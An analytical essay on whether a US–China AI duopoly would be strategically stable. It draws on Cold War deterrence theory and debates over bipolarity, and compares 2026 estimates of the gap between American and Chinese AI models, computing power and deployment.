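# Would a US–China AI duopoly be strategically stable?

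## What strategic stability means

Strategic stability means that neither of two rival powers has a strong incentive to attack first or to build up arms without limit. American strategists developed the idea around 1960 for the nuclear rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union. It has two parts. Crisis stability means that neither side is under pressure to strike first once a confrontation has begun. Arms-race stability means that neither is under pressure in peacetime to build faster because the other is building. Analysts now apply both ideas to artificial intelligence, particularly to a duopoly in which the United States and China hold nearly all of the most advanced AI. Some scholars of international relations, including Kenneth Waltz, held that a bipolar system, with two dominant states, is less prone to major war than a system with several. Whether that would hold for an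 AI duopoly depends on mechanisms that strategists first described for nuclear weapons.

Their original worry was a war that nobody wanted. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) traces the first full account of it to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose that each side's missiles can destroy the other's missiles on the ground. Then whoever fires first in a crisis faces a much weaker reply. Each side knows this, and knows that the other knows it, so each has reason to suspect that the other is about to fire, and that suspicion is itself a reason to fire. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025) treats a 1961 book by Schelling and Morton Halperin as the founding text. In it, they said that few things would be more tragic than a war that broke out because each government wrongly expected the other to start it.

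### Second strike and mutual vulnerability

Schelling and Halperin's remedy was to make waiting safe. A state has a second strike if it can retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a rival's full attack. When both sides have one, they are mutually vulnerable. Neither can prevent the other from destroying it, so firing first gains nothing. As Wilson (2019) puts it in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, superpowers that protect their weapons for use in retaliation are less likely to fight.

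By this standard, submarines are good for stability because they are hard to find and can punish an attack. The early ones had a further advantage, Acton points out, because their missiles were too inaccurate to threaten Soviet forces. An accurate missile in a fixed silo is bad for stability because it threatens the other side's silos and is itself easy to find and target. Missile defences are also bad, because a shield that could never stop a full attack might still stop the weaker retaliation a victim could launch after a first strike.

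Where a state keeps its warheads matters as much as how many it has. By the American estimates that Cameron reports, the Soviet Union in 1980 had 75 percent of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles and 20 percent on submarines. The United States had 24 percent on land-based missiles and 50 percent on submarines. A far larger share of the Soviet arsenal was open to attack, though the two arsenals might look comparable in a simple count.

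### How the two parts come apart

A balance can be stable in a crisis even while both sides build weapons quickly. By the 1970s the Soviet Union had a secure second strike. Some American analysts thought it had been arming to protect its forces and expected it to stop, but it kept building. Acton concludes that a second strike was necessary but not sufficient to end the Soviet build-up, because Soviet leaders had other motives. The United States kept building too. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay on Schelling's legacy, lists what it paid for after the 1972 arms treaties: the MX and Trident D-5 missiles, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. Yet each side could still expect ruin if it fired first, and Acton thinks this did much to prevent direct war between them.

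The early 1960s show the reverse. Although the United States was extending its lead in long-range weapons, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been content with a small, inferior force and was not racing to catch up. That made a crisis more dangerous. Soviet war plans relied exclusively on firing before an American attack could land, partly because Soviet planners were convinced that the Americans meant to do the same. Early in 1962 Khrushchev learned that American officials had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. That news, on Acton's account, helped persuade him to send missiles to Cuba, and worry about the survival of his forces also lay behind the large Soviet build-up he authorised that year.

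Agreements to limit arms don't always make a crisis safer either. The Interim Agreement of 1972 capped the number of missile launchers on each side but left both free to put several warheads on each missile. Suppose, hypothetically, that each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while the victim still has 500 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, the attacker can cover all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800 in reserve. The agreement limited the number of targets while the number of warheads aimed at them grew, and Cameron notes that Schelling himself recognised that it made matters worse. New weapons can also make a crisis safer. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, a polemic against a nuclear freeze,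 cites the move from bombers to missiles in the 1960s, which gave both sides forces that were harder to destroy and less prone to accidents.

Acton prefers to treat crisis and arms-race instability as one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a disarming attack can fire within minutes. It can put its forces on alert within hours or days, as the Chinese defence minister Lin Biao did in October 1969 when he feared a Soviet strike. It can move existing weapons within months, as Khrushchev did, or build new ones over years. This view explains why survivable forces help on every timescale. It explains less about the 1970s, when fear of a first strike was only one of several reasons to build weapons, so the two kinds of instability are worth judging separately.

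### Preventive and preemptive attack

A state attacks preemptively because it believes its rival is about to attack, and preventively because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Preemption happens within hours or days, in response to some sign, true or false, that an attack is coming. A preventive attack needs no such sign, because the attacker fears what the rival will be able to do years from now, even if the rival is peaceful today.

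Preemption is the classic failure of crisis stability. Prevention fits neither part neatly, because it arises from peacetime competition but leads to a war that can begin without a crisis. It is also the danger that writers on AI discuss most. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, considers preventive attack the path to war most relevant to a race for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or outdoes people across a broad range of tasks. A trailing state might attack to halt its rival's progress, and a leading one to preserve its advantage. Writers in this field use the terms loosely. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describe a permanently trailing nation's strike on the leader's AI programme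 as preemptive, though strictly it is preventive.

Acton favours a very narrow definition of strategic stability, under which a relationship is stable if neither party has or perceives a reason to change its forces out of fear that the other might use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. This keeps debates about missiles clear, but it leaves out a state that attacks because it is falling behind. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, uses a wider definition that suits AI better. He considers two or more countries strategically stable when they perceive a stable balance of power, in both capabilities and intentions, so that none needs to start or escalate a war unless it does so deliberately.

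### Neither friendship nor the end of war

In Horowitz's account, war can still happen under stable conditions, but it should happen only deliberately, when one or both sides decide that a challenge to their core interests leaves no other recourse. A war over Taiwan that China and the United States each knowingly chose would be consistent with strategic stability, but a war they fought because each feared that the other was about to strike its missiles or satellites would not. Some argue that stability can even encourage smaller wars, because governments that are confident that nobody will start a nuclear war may feel freer to risk a lesser one. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox.

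Strategic stability is also distinct from friendly relations. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* dates the real settlement between the superpowers to 1963, when the United States committed to keeping West Germany from acquiring its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union dropped its demands on West Berlin. The United States then had overwhelming nuclear superiority, so the balance was unstable by the strategists' standard. Relations worsened in the later 1970s, after the arms treaties had supposedly made the balance stable.

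The same essay makes a harder objection, that the theory rests on bad history. Schelling's generation thought of Pearl Harbor as a surprise attack and of the First World War as a war caused by mobilisation timetables. Most historians now think deliberate political choices caused the First World War, and by the summer of 1941 both Washington and Tokyo understood that war was very likely. If governments rarely stumble into wars, stability is protection against a rare event. Acton answers that advocates of stability never thought weapons alone caused wars. They claimed that if relations become severely strained for any reason, it is better that nobody feels pushed to fire first. The objection does limit the theory, since no arrangement of forces will settle a political quarrel. But the theory is still relevant to the United States and China, which already have a serious quarrel over Taiwan.

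Governments also use the term to serve their own interests. Cameron argues that in the arms talks of the 1980s, American officials called heavy Soviet missiles destabilising and pressed for cuts in them, while leaving their own accurate new systems largely unconstrained. The Soviet side used the term to defend mutual vulnerability, which would have limited the American advantage in technology. Acton reports that many Chinese writers doubt the classic concept applies to relations with the United States at all, because it assumes a balance and symmetry that the two countries lack. A trailing power has some reason to interpret a leading power's appeal to stability as a request to stay behind.

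### An AI duopoly and what might upset it

In a US–China AI duopoly, those two countries would hold nearly all advanced AI capability, and every other state would depend on them or do without. "AI power" can mean at least three things: possession of the best models, the supply of chips and energy needed to train models and run them at scale, and the extent to which armies, factories and government offices use AI. The duopoly could be complete in one of these and partial in another. Pruet and colleagues expect that if the important capabilities need far more computing power than anyone has yet used, only the United States and perhaps China could reach them. If they need little, small groups could have them too, and there would be no duopoly.

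Two countries can also each lead in different things. The United States leads in models, though the size of its lead is disputed. But Mueller raises the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to follow closely, let the Americans reach general intelligence first, and count on using the technology better. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that Chinese experts rate application and diffusion as highly as raw model capability. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, compared a military that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If one state measures the balance by models and the other by use, both could believe they are ahead, which would be calming, or both could believe they are behind, which would not.

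A US–China AI duopoly would be strategically stable if neither country had strong reasons to strike first or to build up without limit. Waltz's school argues that two-power systems tend to be stable. Four features of AI make people doubt how far that argument would apply to an AI duopoly.

Nobody knows at what point, if any, an AI lead would become a decisive strategic advantage, one so large that its holder could dominate every rival. Mazarr expects superintelligence, AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, to emerge through many small steps, with no single moment that would justify an attack. He finds this reassuring, but it is less reassuring if leaders believe there is such a moment, because they will act on that belief.

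The balance of power may also shift quickly. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes strong feedback loops in AI development that could cause such a shift and make it practically impossible for laggards to catch up while growth continues. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that a shift like this would raise the odds of great-power conflict.

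AI also lacks an equivalent of the nuclear second strike. A submarine that survives an attack deters the attacker however many missiles the attacker has, but a surviving AI system does not reliably do so, since much of its value in war or trade depends on how it compares with the rival's. Mazarr, who regards guaranteed retaliation as the true source of the Cold War's nuclear peace, thinks states would have to build some analogue to it. The nuclear second strike might be enough on its own. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. If he is right, the absence of an AI equivalent matters much less.

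Finally, AI progress is hard to observe, whereas missiles can be counted. Sarah Kreps writes in the same collection that the meaningful advances in AI are in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters, where outsiders have trouble judging them. A state that cannot see what its rival has will tend to assume the worst, which can speed up a peacetime buildup as easily as it can prompt a first strike in a crisis. Kreps thinks this opacity is more dangerous than AI's power, and would prefer fast progress in the open to slow progress in secret. Miles Brundage, another contributor, thinks speed is the problem, because companies and governments in a hurry cut corners on safety.

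## Why two powers might be safer than many

In "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964), the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a world with two great powers is more stable than one with several. The traditional view in diplomacy favoured several, because they could change partners to check whichever grew too strong, and two hostile blocs armed with nuclear weapons looked much worse. Waltz gave his argument its lasting form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). By stability he meant roughly that a system lasts and its great powers don't fight one another, which is a broader idea than strategic stability.

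### Waltz's argument

Waltz first argued that a two-power world has no peripheries: a loss for one power anywhere looks like a gain for the other, so neither ignores distant events. In January 1950 the American secretary of state described a defence line in Asia that left out South Korea, but when North Korea invaded that June, the United States went to war within days. In the 1930s there were seven great powers, and when Japan seized Manchuria each of the others could hope that somebody else would deal with it.

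Competition between two powers also spreads to more areas as it intensifies. The United States and the Soviet Union competed over missiles, economic growth, space flight and the loyalty of small states, and each treated the other's success in any area as a challenge. Waltz thought this was useful because a power that watches every area notices an unfavourable trend while it is still small.

Waltz counted the nearly constant pressure and recurring crises of a two-power world in its favour, though most people would count them against it. He reasoned that a crisis occurs when one state tries to change something and another resists. On this view, quiet years are worrying when nobody is resisting, because that leads to a large war later.

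When two powers are far stronger than all others, the balance between them can survive major shifts in alliances. The United States "lost" China to communism in 1949, the Soviet Union lost it as an ally around 1960, and France left NATO's military command in 1966. Any of these changes would have upset a balance among five or six comparable states, but none much altered the balance between the superpowers, because each superpower supplied most of its own side's strength.

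Waltz's 1979 book centres on how states balance against one another. A state can respond to a stronger rival by finding allies or by building up its own strength, which is called internal balancing. Waltz considered internal balancing more reliable and more precise. Allies may defect, arrive late or start quarrels of their own. The political scientist Frank Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* (1984) illustrates the danger with the events of 1914. Germany could not risk losing Austria-Hungary, its only European ally, so it backed Austria-Hungary unconditionally against Serbia, and most of Europe was soon at war. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could force Britain and France to abandon their seizure of the Suez Canal because it did not need either of them to survive.

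The typical mistake in a two-power system is overreaction, while in a system of many powers it is miscalculation, because leaders misjudge who threatens them, who will help them, and how strong a coalition will be. Waltz (2000) restated the point, arguing that uncertainty about the powers' relative capabilities multiplies as their number grows. He thought overreaction was the lesser evil because it leads only to extra spending and limited wars, whereas miscalculation can lead to a war among all the great powers.

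The limited wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people, so "lesser" applies only from the superpowers' point of view. The political scientist Barry Posen called bipolarity "a system of chronic overreaction". Waltz accepted poor arms-race stability and frequent crises in return for a low chance that any crisis would become a general war.

### Mearsheimer's version

John Mearsheimer, another American realist, made a simpler version of the argument in "Back to the Future", a 1990 article about Europe after the Cold War. When there are two great powers, only one pair can fight a great-power war, and each additional power adds more pairs. Imbalances of power are also larger among several powers, because two can gang up on a third, and deterrence is harder because each state must judge the strength and resolve of more rivals. Mearsheimer therefore predicted that if the superpowers left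 Central Europe, the continent would become multipolar again and much more prone to war.

The forecast fared badly. *Assumption Testing* (2023), a review of common claims about polarity by the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls it highly inaccurate and adds that the war in Ukraine is hardly the contest of all against all that Mearsheimer expected. But the forecast assumed that both Soviet and American troops would leave Europe, and only the Soviets left. The Americans stayed and NATO expanded, so Europe never became the group of independent, competing great powers that the article described.

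### The case for many powers

In the same year as Waltz's essay, Deutsch and Singer (1964) reached the opposite conclusion in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, starting from the same count of pairs that Mearsheimer would later use. Among *n* powers there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers make one pair, three make three, five make ten and eight make twenty-eight. Mearsheimer counted each pair as two states that could go to war, while Deutsch and Singer noted that the same two states could also trade, ally or reach agreements. With two powers, every conflict sets the same states against each other, and each comes to see the other simply as the enemy. With five, two states that dispute a border may still be trading partners, and a state that may need its opponent next year has reason not to ruin relations completely.

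Deutsch and Singer also argued that having more rivals divides a government's attention. A government with one rival can direct all its suspicion at that rival, but with four equally powerful rivals, each gets about a quarter. They connected this to the arms races modelled by Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician who described how each side's spending rises in response to the other's. If a government notices and responds to only part of what each rival does, the arms race slows down.

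Waltz agreed that more powers would divide a government's attention, but thought divided attention led governments to miscalculate. The two sides were partly talking about different dangers. Richardson's spiral is a failure of arms-race stability, and it worsens when rivals give each other their full attention. Miscalculation does most of its harm in a confrontation, when a leader has to guess what several governments will do. So a two-power system might be more prone to arms races but less prone to miscalculation in a confrontation.

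Wayman thinks the disagreement was also partly verbal, because "bipolar" can describe either the distribution of power, when two states are so strong that neither depends on allies for its defence, or the pattern of alliances, when nearly every state belongs to one of two hostile camps. Europe in the early 1950s was bipolar in both ways. By the early 1970s it still had two dominant powers, but trade and diplomacy had loosened the camps. During the Second World War it had two camps but at least three powers that needed one another. Waltz's argument concerns the distribution of power, and much of Deutsch and Singer's concerns the camps, so both could be right. If they are, the safest arrangement would be two very strong states and many others with ties to both.

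An AI duopoly might not look like that. If every other state has to get its most advanced AI from the United States or China, its choice of supplier may determine much of its foreign policy, and the two camps would become more rigid just as power became concentrated. How far this happens depends partly on whether the two suppliers sell freely or demand loyalty in return.

### The declining power with only one opponent

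Waltz's argument covers the balance of power at a given moment but largely leaves out shifts in that balance, a weakness that Deutsch and Singer did not discuss. In 1996 the political scientist Dale Copeland argued that great wars usually begin with a strong state that expects to decline, and that such a state is more tempted to attack in a two-power system than in one with several powers.

If the strongest of five great powers is declining and attacks another, others may join against it, and even a victory would leave it exhausted and facing three fresh rivals. It therefore needs to be far stronger than its rivals before war looks attractive. With only two great powers, no third state can change the outcome or profit from the war, and victory would settle the contest. A declining state can then consider war when it is only equal to its rival, or even somewhat weaker. Waltz thought having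 one opponent made judgement easy, but it also makes victory more valuable and war simpler to plan.

Copeland describes a preventive attack, which doesn't require the error Waltz feared, because the declining state may have read the trend correctly. In a US–China AI duopoly, a rapid shift in the balance would leave the declining state with exactly one opponent, and if the lead changed hands often, each side might be in that position at some point.

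Copeland's theory is hard to test because scholars disagree about which systems had two powers. His leading cases include the wars between Sparta and Athens and between Carthage and Rome, both of which he places in two-power systems. Wayman uses the war between Sparta and Athens as an example of multipolarity, arguing that both cities depended on coalitions, Athens on the navy of Corcyra and Sparta on the wealth of Corinth. The same war is therefore evidence against two-power stability in Copeland's account and against multipolar stability in Wayman's.

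### What the statistical tests found

Wayman studied the question using the Correlates of War data, which record wars and the population, industry and armed forces of states since 1816. He looked only at the major powers, which numbered between four and eight, and measured their capabilities about every five years from 1815 to 1965. He called a period bipolar if the two strongest held more than half of all the major powers' capabilities. He then measured the wars of the following five years in nation-months, the sum of the months each participant spent fighting.

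Multipolar periods made up 34 percent of the time and produced 27 percent of the interstate wars involving major powers, a difference too small to be meaningful. But about three-quarters of the wars that began in multipolar periods were large, including both world wars, while about three-quarters of those that began in bipolar periods were small. This is decent support for Waltz's claim that two-power systems have smaller wars, but not for the idea that they have fewer.

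But Wayman's result depends heavily on its definition of bipolarity. If two-thirds of the 150 years were bipolar, that is about a century, and the Cold War accounts for only the last twenty years of it. In the other eighty or so, Europe had five or more great powers by the usual lists. The result may well show that wars stay smaller when power is concentrated, but it is weaker evidence about a world with two great powers, because the data include so few years of one.

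Wayman built a separate index for alliances, which fell as the major powers gathered into blocs bound by defence pacts. It was almost unrelated to the concentration of power (a correlation of 0.01), which supports his view that alliances and the concentration of power are different things. In the twentieth century, periods when the blocs loosened tended to see less war than the period before (a correlation of −0.56), as Deutsch and Singer would expect. In the nineteenth century, looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility in that era may have led governments to leave blocs to keep their options open, which would make loose alliances a symptom of approaching war, but he did not have the data to test this.

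Another political scientist, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, reached a different result for the twentieth century. He counted blocs among all states and calculated the number of pairs between them with the same formula, *n*(*n* − 1)/2. The number of pairs correlated with the amount of war over the next five years (0.32), and increases in that number correlated more strongly (0.52). Wayman objected that this method gives a bloc consisting of Finland and Mongolia the same weight as NATO. In 1960, that bloc raised the count from 45 pairs to 55. Bueno de Mesquita's measure ranks the 1950s among the most multipolar decades of the period, although by Wayman's they were the most tightly divided into blocs since Napoleon.

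Other researchers disagree even about the direction of the effect. Michael Haas concluded in 1970 that bipolar systems have fewer but longer wars, a finding Wayman attributed to impressionistic labelling of whole eras. According to a Stimson Center review, the literature finds more wars under multipolarity, mostly civil wars and small conflicts, which is nearly the reverse of Wayman's result. The review also notes that three studies classified the year 1919 in three different ways. The correlations aren't very useful when researchers can't agree on how to classify polarity. The review quotes the political scientist Joseph Grieco, who found "very few empirical or logical grounds" for thinking that polarity affects the chance of war at all.

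Some evidence suggests that competition among three powers is especially dangerous. Motin compared three such periods: the wars of Alexander the Great's successors, China's Three Kingdoms, and the last phase of China's Northern and Southern Dynasties. He found that three-power systems were more prone to devastating great-power war than systems with two powers or with many. The two weaker powers tended to combine against the strongest, and when one power collapsed, the others rushed to seize what it left. Three old cases can't establish a law, but they suggest that adding a third power doesn't necessarily make a two-power system safer.

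### Why the Cold War is weak evidence

Most people who believe two-power systems are stable do so because the United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly. That is only one case, and the two countries came close to fighting several times, including over Cuba in 1962.

The Cold War is also heavily confounded, because both superpowers had a nuclear second strike for much of it. Either the presence of only two powers or secure nuclear retaliation could explain the peace, and there is no historical comparison that would separate them. The industrial age has had no two-power rivalry without nuclear weapons, and the Stimson Center argues that no multipolar system has yet taken hold with them. Waltz's own argument mixed the two explanations, since Wayman's summary of it lists the superpowers' second-strike forces alongside their dominance. By 1993 Waltz was writing that nuclear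 weapons could restore much of the clarity that multipolarity takes away.

Uncertainty over whether bipolarity or nuclear weapons kept the Cold War peaceful matters less for a US–China duopoly than for the theory that two powers are safer than many. Both countries have nuclear weapons, so both possible causes of that peace would be present again. The distinction would matter if AI weakened one of these causes. If the threat of nuclear retaliation was the main cause, and AI made retaliation doubtful, having only two powers would do little to keep the peace.

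### Is US–China bipolarity like the Soviet kind?

Whether the world is bipolar is disputed. In *Back to Bipolarity*, Lind (2024) addressed this by examining how strong great powers have usually been. Using historians' lists of great powers between 1820 and 1990, she compared each with the leading state of its day. The middle half of these powers had between 17 and 45 percent of the leader's GDP, with a median of 27 percent. Total GDP distinguished great powers from other states well, as did GDP multiplied by GDP per person, which accounts for wealth as well as size. GDP per person alone did not, because many small countries are rich.

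*The Multipolar Mirage* (Lind 2025) puts China's GDP at 130 percent of America's, compared with 44 percent for the Soviet Union. (The figures adjust for differences in local prices, which raises China's.) On the combined measure of size and wealth, China reaches 36 percent of the American level, and the Soviet Union reached 16. Even if China's economy were half the size its statistics imply, it would still be much larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was. China trails the Soviet Union only in military spending, where it spends 32 percent as much as America and the Soviet Union spent about the same as America. But the Soviet Union spent as much as 14 percent of its GDP to do that, and China spends about 2 percent.

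A great power can sustain a dangerous rivalry without being near parity, so an American lead in AI would not by itself end the competition. China also has much more room for internal balancing than the Soviet Union had. That should help Waltz's mechanism work, since the trailing side can respond with its own resources, but it could also let an arms race last longer before either side ran short of money.

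The Stimson Center prefers the term "unbalanced multipolarity", meaning that there are two leading powers but the second tier also matters. The American and communist blocs together produced 88 percent of the world's GDP in 1950, and they now produce 57 percent. Lind accepts that middle powers have grown, but counts none of them as great powers. India and Russia come close to qualifying on economic size but fall far short on military spending, while Japan and Germany have large enough economies but have not built the armies. William Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks still regard the United States as the only superpower. An AI duopoly could exist under any of these descriptions. Its two members would have to deal with states that were weak in AI but strong in other areas, and that might be able to sell chips, energy or bases to the highest bidder.

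Geography is the other difference. The Norwegian scholar Øystein Tunsjø, in *The New Superpower Rivalry*, agrees that bipolarity has returned but doubts that it will resemble the Cold War. Soviet and American armies faced each other on land in the middle of Europe. America's main allies in Asia do not border China, and water and the American navy protect them from its army. Tunsjø therefore expects a weaker arms race than in the early Cold War but a higher risk of limited war. In Europe, any fighting might have led to invasion and then nuclear war, and fear of that made both sides careful. At sea, a leader might believe that a fight could stay small. Tunsjø's *Another Long Peace?* suggests that one side might even launch a first strike on the other's navy, judging all-out war unlikely to follow.

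In the terms used here, Tunsjø predicts that arms-race stability will be better than in Cold War Europe and crisis stability worse. The prediction about crises has held up better than the one about arms races, since China has considerably enlarged both its navy and its nuclear arsenal since he wrote in about 2018. His reason for expecting restraint in peacetime also doesn't carry over to AI, because an ocean that protects Japan from Chinese tanks doesn't slow a competition in computing power. His reason for worrying about a small war at sea doesn't depend on AI.

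Tunsjø expects the rivalry to stay concentrated in East Asian waters, with fewer proxy wars elsewhere, because China still has to secure its own region. Lind sees it spreading already, and points to American pressure on Venezuela and on Panama over Chinese commercial ties. The evidence since 2018 favours Lind, and also Waltz's claim that two-power systems have no peripheries. Waltz meant that claim to be reassuring, but it also means a crisis can begin in every place where both powers insist on responding.

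### What the argument needs

Waltz's case depends on four conditions, which he mostly took for granted because the Cold War of the 1960s and 1970s roughly met them.

The two powers have to be able to measure each other's strength, which is easier with two powers than with five, but only if they measure the things that matter. Lind describes a widely used index of national power built from population, industry and military figures. It showed the Soviet Union overtaking the United States in the 1970s, just as the Soviet economy was falling behind the technological frontier, and it ranked India ahead of France, Germany and Britain in 2007. The index measured size but not sophistication. A government that judged an AI rival by the number of its data centres or engineers could make the same mistake, even with only one rival to assess.

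A stable balance also requires change to be slow enough for the trailing power to respond. Internal balancing, in which a state builds up its own strength, takes years because it requires factories, training and budgets. In one of the fastest cases, the United States went from having the world's nineteenth-largest military in 1939 to having by far the strongest five years later. The Soviet Union needed four years after Hiroshima to test an atomic bomb, and about twenty more to match the American missile force. The balance survived those gaps because the United States could not, or would not, use its lead to end the rivalry. If a lead in AI could become decisive in months, the trailing side would have no time to catch up, and might see an attack, or a deal on whatever terms it could get, as its only remaining choices.

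The case for two powers being safer than many depends on neither being able to win with a single blow. When Waltz called overreaction the lesser evil, he assumed that a superpower could survive its mistakes, such as wasting money on an unnecessary weapon or losing a war in Asia. That assumption fails if a rival can win through one surprise, whether a disarming strike or a technical breakthrough. Copeland's declining state then has something to gain by moving first, and a leader who would otherwise have tolerated a setback has to treat each one as potentially decisive.

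Finally, each rival needs to be able to see what the other is doing, and close attention does not guarantee that. Waltz assumed that a power with one opponent would watch it closely and so get good information. In the late 1950s American officials and politicians watched the Soviet Union closely, and many concluded that it was building long-range missiles much faster than the United States, creating a so-called missile gap. In 1961 photographs from the first reconnaissance satellites showed that it had only a handful. By then the United States had already started a large missile programme.

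## How large the lead is and how fast it changes

Waltz's argument holds only if change is slow enough for a trailing power to respond. Estimates made in 2026 put the best Chinese models between two and about eight months behind the best American ones, depending heavily on who measured the gap. The American lead in computing power is much larger, but China may be ahead in some kinds of AI use.

### The gap between the best models

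The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single index, which sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. A Chinese model's lag is the number of months between its release and that of the first American model to reach its score. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released in November 2025, scored about 145. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so Kimi was just under seven months behind. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14, and every model at the frontier in that period was American.

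These delays are approximate. Kimi K2 Thinking's score could be between about 143 and 147, given Epoch AI's margin of error. Epoch AI calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so that four-point range covers more than three months of progress. The comparison also leaves out models that companies have built but not released.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) rates AI models with a method used in school examinations, treating each model as a student and each task as a question. It estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together. On its scale, an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had tested, at 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5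 would solve it about 93 percent of the time. DeepSeek's model matched GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

DeepSeek's choice of tests made the delay look like two months. CAISI is part of the US government, but it committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers were unlikely to have trained on. Those tests accounted for most of the difference. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI found that this Chinese model solved 98.6 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, against 99.5 percent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A test can't measure the gap between two models when both score close to 100 percent. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview 80 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal to an American model released six months earlier.

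Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the gap at 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June, after a year in which it averaged 10 to 15 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October it was about 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap at 2.7 percent in March, so the two organizations must be measuring different things. A small percentage gap can also mean a long delay. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed closed ones by an average of eight points. That is about 5 percent of the score and four months of progress.

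Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, shows how quickly opinion can change. Analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Anthropic's Fable until early 2027, as Fortune (2026) reported. K3 beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at designing web pages and interfaces in tests by the evaluator Arena, and headlines such as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) followed within a day. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

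However, a joint British and American test of hacking skills, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), placed K3 significantly below the newest American models. On tasks that required working attacks on software, American models scored 76.2 percent and K3 scored 32.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Hacking skill matters more to the military balance than web design does. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz estimated in *On Kimi K3* that the model was at least four months behind overall, with six as his best guess.

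The gap has narrowed since 2023, though by less than some Chinese accounts suggest. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily, a state newspaper, that China was two to three years behind before DeepSeek emerged and two to three months behind afterwards. Epoch's range of four to 14 months suggests that he overstated the earlier gap and understated the later one.

### Chips, money and use

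The difference in computing power is far larger. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* puts the US share of the world's GPU cluster performance in May 2025 at about 75 percent, and China's at 15 percent. GPUs are the chips that train and run AI models. AI News, citing Stanford's index, reported that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. That figure counts buildings of every size, so it is a poor measure of capacity.

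The figures by country understate the computing power Chinese companies can use, because those companies also rent American chips in data centres abroad, especially in South-East Asia. They also overstate it, because they don't account for software problems. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese government research academy, told China Daily that Chinese chips often run on incompatible software, so developers lose time adapting models to each one.

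Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 and $12.4 billion into Chinese AI, according to ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment*. Chinese state funds narrow the gap, but it is probably still substantial.

The United States has five times China's computing power, but this has so far given it a lead of only months in model quality. The extra computing power may matter more for running models than for building them. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about five times as many copies to write software, search for weaknesses in networks or do research. This advantage is vulnerable because one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes almost all the leading chips in American data centres.

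Deployment is harder to rank. The Next Web (2026) reports that 28.3 percent of Americans use generative AI, which puts the United States 24th in the world, far behind Singapore at 61 percent. China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, though many industrial robots use little AI. In the month to early October 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models. OpenRouter does not count people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so its ranking is mainly evidence that Chinese models are popular with developers looking for a good price.

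Chinese policy prioritizes deployment. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that policymakers in Beijing want AI to improve manufacturing, healthcare and government services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that China's open models reinforce its industrial strength. A six-month lag in models matters little if the value of AI comes mainly from use, but widespread use would not make up for the lag if the value comes from having the best system first.

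### What closes a lead

The cheapest way to catch up is to learn what worked. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which improve their answers by working for longer before they respond. The announcement alone showed rivals that the approach was worth the money. DeepSeek released R1, which uses the same approach, in January 2025, and it scored higher on Epoch's index than the smaller of OpenAI's first two reasoning models. Rivals also learn from published papers and from researchers who change employers or return home.

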